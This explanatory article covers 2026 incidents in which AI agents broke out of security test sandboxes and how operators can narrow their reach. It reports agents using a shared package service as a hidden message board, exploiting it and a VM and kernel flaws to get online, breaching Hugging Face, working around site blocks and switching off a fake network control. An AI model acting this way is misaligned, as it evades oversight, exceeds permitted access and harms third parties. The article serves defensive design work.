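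According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container, with tools such as a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. The containers had no direct connection to the internet. They got packages from Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could connect to the internet, and many runs logged in to it with the same credential.

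Artifactory had the same position in this graph as the proxy in the employer's network. An attacker in a container had to subvert only Artifactory to get online. Artifactory also linked the containers to one another, because agents could store files there. The shared credential did not show which run had stored a file.

### Notes in the package service

Agents began using that link two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent in a training run needed files it could not download for its task. It tried to get online through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. Four days later another agent left a note in the service asking others to upload a file it was missing. On 13 May other agents started finding such notes and adding their own, using the service as a message board.

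The agents did this with the credential that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. Artifactory was storing and returning files as it should, so a search for vulnerabilities in it would have found nothing to fix. The mistake was in the graph, which gave runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart a common place to write.

On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to get internet access, relying partly on information from the message board. Around the same time, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents were going online without permission. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the board's importance.

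### From the package service to Hugging Face

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of Artifactory. After a monitoring alert, staff trace the activity to ExploitGym but advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents makes Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI discovers the takeover, rebuilds the service, removes the shared credential from new runs and blocks the vulnerable routes. |
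| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests. |
| 8 July | Agents get online through the rebuilt service and start a new message board in it. |
| 9 July | Two agents separately take control of the virtual machine around their containers. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack and start containing them. |

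On 9 July, the containers failed to hold the two agents, but controlling the virtual machine did not get either of them online. When one tried to connect to the internet directly, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, and it got out through Artifactory instead. Other agents had used that route the day before. A stronger container might have kept the two agents out of the virtual machine, but it would have left the route through Artifactory open.

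Once online, the agents gained further access that nobody at OpenAI could have mapped in advance. They found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet. They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it to relay their requests. At Hugging Face, they ran code on 41 production workers, obtained production credentials and administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

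The alert on 19 July came eleven and a half days after agents first got online through the rebuilt service and three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Agents in other runs had triggered it by attacking OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face. That day, agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape an Artifactory container and take over its host machine. Isolation failed in this case, but OpenAI found that the escape played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

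Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. As well as leaking data between runs, shared storage gave every run the discoveries of all the others, so an estimate based on one agent in one run would have been far too low.

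### Other incidents of 2026

The cases involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agents differ in which condition failed, and in some of them the agents did not have to get past anything. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, agenti AI fuori dalle sandbox* groups all three as companies whose agents got past their sandboxes.

The permitted-actions condition failed where testers had left internet access on. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, unknowingly gave an imaginary target company a name that matched a real domain. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, models in a handful of runs used this access to try to get into the real domain, although nobody had told them to leave the simulation. Hexnode, a software company, reports that one of OpenAI's models got into the live site through a basic vulnerability, and that OpenAI did not consider this a sandbox escape. A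 stronger sandbox with the same settings would also have let the model through.

Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during misconfigured security tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* points out that in such cases the technology enforced different boundaries from those described in the instructions.

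The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in July. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the institute reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two of its tests. It knows of no real-world harm and attributes the incident partly to its own design choices.

The condition on reachable systems failed in October, when the safety company Trajectory Labs told agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and never to give up. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that about 40 agents probed the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, and sent 36,411 requests in three hours. The network allowed them to contact the site at that stage.

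Trajectory Labs then gave the agents a copy of the website and tried to cut them off from the real one. It redirected the site's name to the copy, but some agents connected to the site's IP address instead. When it blocked the addresses they had used, an agent found another. When it added a proxy to prevent direct connections, an agent read the site's public pages through an outside service that fetches web pages. These measures all tried to block one site on an otherwise open network. A strict allowlist would also have blocked the page-fetching service, unless someone had put it on the list. The agents also used a shared package cache as a message board, as OpenAI's agents had done in May. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data.

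Other public services have extended agents' reach in the same way. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by 6 March at the latest, agents were using a website that scans other sites for threats to get around limits on their internet access. The researchers link at least some of this activity to OpenAI's agents. A follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes two failed attempts to hack government sites. The researchers found no case in which agents obtained non-public information. Agents can also share storage in places no operator would think to check. *Outsiders catch 3,700 agents a lab couldn't see* (Linford, 2026) reports that about 3,700 agents calling themselves OpenAI's had posted about 18,000 messages on a public wiki.

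A reachable service can also withstand this kind of attack, because a service with internet access does not have to relay whatever it receives. In November an attacker used an AI agent to probe Perplexity, an AI company. The agent tried to make Perplexity's servers send requests to internal systems on its behalf, and at its peak it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports that Perplexity's checks on outgoing requests and on permissions blocked every attempt. The agent did compromise two other companies, finding a customer's credential that still worked at one and an exposed management interface at the other. The account of the defence is Perplexity's own, and the attacker was outside its network, not in a sandbox with permission to use a service.

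We cannot tell from these cases how often agents get out, because they include only escapes that someone noticed and reported. An early version of Claude broke into outside systems in January, and Anthropic discovered this only in August, although it had already carried out a review. ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור* reports this case and another in which an OpenAI agent got online from an environment that should have had no internet access. Monitoring caught that agent within minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and the agent kept running for more than two hours.

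### Narrowing the reach

Operators can remove links from the graph in several ways, and each takes something away from the agents:

| Remedy | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the package service's own internet access | The route through the service to the internet | Staff must load new packages, and an agent that needs a missing one has to wait or do without |
| Give each run its own credential | Uncertainty about which run sent a request | Software to issue and cancel credentials |
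| Let no two runs write to the same storage | The message board | Agents cannot reuse each other's work, and each run needs its own copies of packages |
| Allow no network at all | Every reachable service | Agents cannot browse or install anything that is not already in the sandbox |

Cutting the service's internet access would have helped most in July, provided a separate firewall enforced the cut. If Artifactory had enforced it, agents that took over Artifactory could have restored the access. As a compromise, the firewall could let the service contact only a few public package registries. Agents would lose little, but an attacker who controlled the service might be able to leave data in those registries for someone else to collect, since public registries accept packages from almost anyone.

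Separate credentials would probably not have prevented the attack. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new runs by 6 July, but agents still got online through the rebuilt service on 8 July. But separate credentials would have let staff see which runs were writing notes in May and shut out only those runs.

Making the storage read-only for agents would have stopped the message board as it worked in May, but it would not stop agents who had taken over the service. Even a read-only cache keeps a copy of each newly requested package, and another run may be able to detect the change. This covert channel is much slower than a shared file. Giving each run a private cache closes the channel but can multiply downloads. If 1,200 runs each need the same 500 megabytes, they download 600 gigabytes in total.

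On 20 July OpenAI denied its research containers all outbound connections, then removed Artifactory from the environment. Its longer-term plan bars high-risk runs from reaching the internet, directly or through other services, except through a cached web service that some work needs. Two independent layers of network controls enforce this, and the agents' code runs in virtual machines. OpenAI designed this on the assumption that attackers may take over any single machine or service. The cached web service remains reachable, so OpenAI must trust it or show that an attacker who controls it gets no further.

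Operators must also enforce a network ban from outside the sandbox. Trajectory Labs put agents in environments with no internet connection and included a fake control that appeared to be blocking the network. The agents switched it off in all three complete runs. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that the company now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to security.

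Removing access can also make tasks impossible, and impossible tasks seem to have driven much of the agents' behaviour. The agents that wrote the first notes in May were missing files. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An operator who cuts off the network should check that agents can finish their tasks with the access that remains.

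Many users lose less than it might seem, because packages can be installed before the network is disconnected, as in the cloud version of Codex. The researcher would add her wage data only after the disconnection. If the agent later needed another package, she would have to start a fresh sandbox, because reconnecting the old one could let any malicious package send out the data.

Monitoring can shorten an incident, but it does not change which services the code can reach. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the breach if someone had acted on the alert, but in June staff had received an alert and let the test continue.

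### Poor engineering or a different adversary

Some security specialists see the July incident as ordinary bad engineering. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving the sandboxed agents access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". The research firm Forrester argues that developers must prove that their test environments can contain the abilities they expose. TechRadar compares the incident to familiar mistakes, such as blocking one route with a firewall and overlooking another.

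Much evidence supports this reading. Bernstein's test would have flagged the design before any agent ran, because an attacker who controlled a container could attack the one service the container could reach. The notes in May required no security skill. OpenAI also resumed its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over Artifactory. Keirstead's objection is too strong for the environment as a whole, since some of OpenAI's research needed packages. But providing them did not require a service with shared storage and its own route to the internet.

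OpenAI instead argues that organisations can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. It calls this the first known case in which a group of automated agents attacked others without authorisation. In the past, the designer of a test environment could leave a large package service within reach because the programs being tested would not look for unknown flaws in it. In this case many agents did look, and Willison (2026) notes that a new release of Artifactory lists eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

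The rebuilt service gives the best evidence for OpenAI's reading. Its engineers had blocked the routes they knew about, as a competent team normally would after a break-in, and agents found another way out in less than two days. Poor engineering explains why there was a route at all, but not why the repair failed so quickly. Perplexity's experience is evidence against this reading, since its checks withstood two weeks of automated attack, but the attacker's agent may have been much weaker than OpenAI's research model.

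Commentators also disagree about what the agents were trying to do. Fortune (2026) describes them as looking for the test's answers, and quotes a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. A network designer does not have to settle this, because the same links would have let the agents out either way.

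Better-behaved models would help, but not enough to replace the network controls. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions made a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Of the 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 joined the attack. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven, and one agent that takes over a shared service can open the route for all the others.
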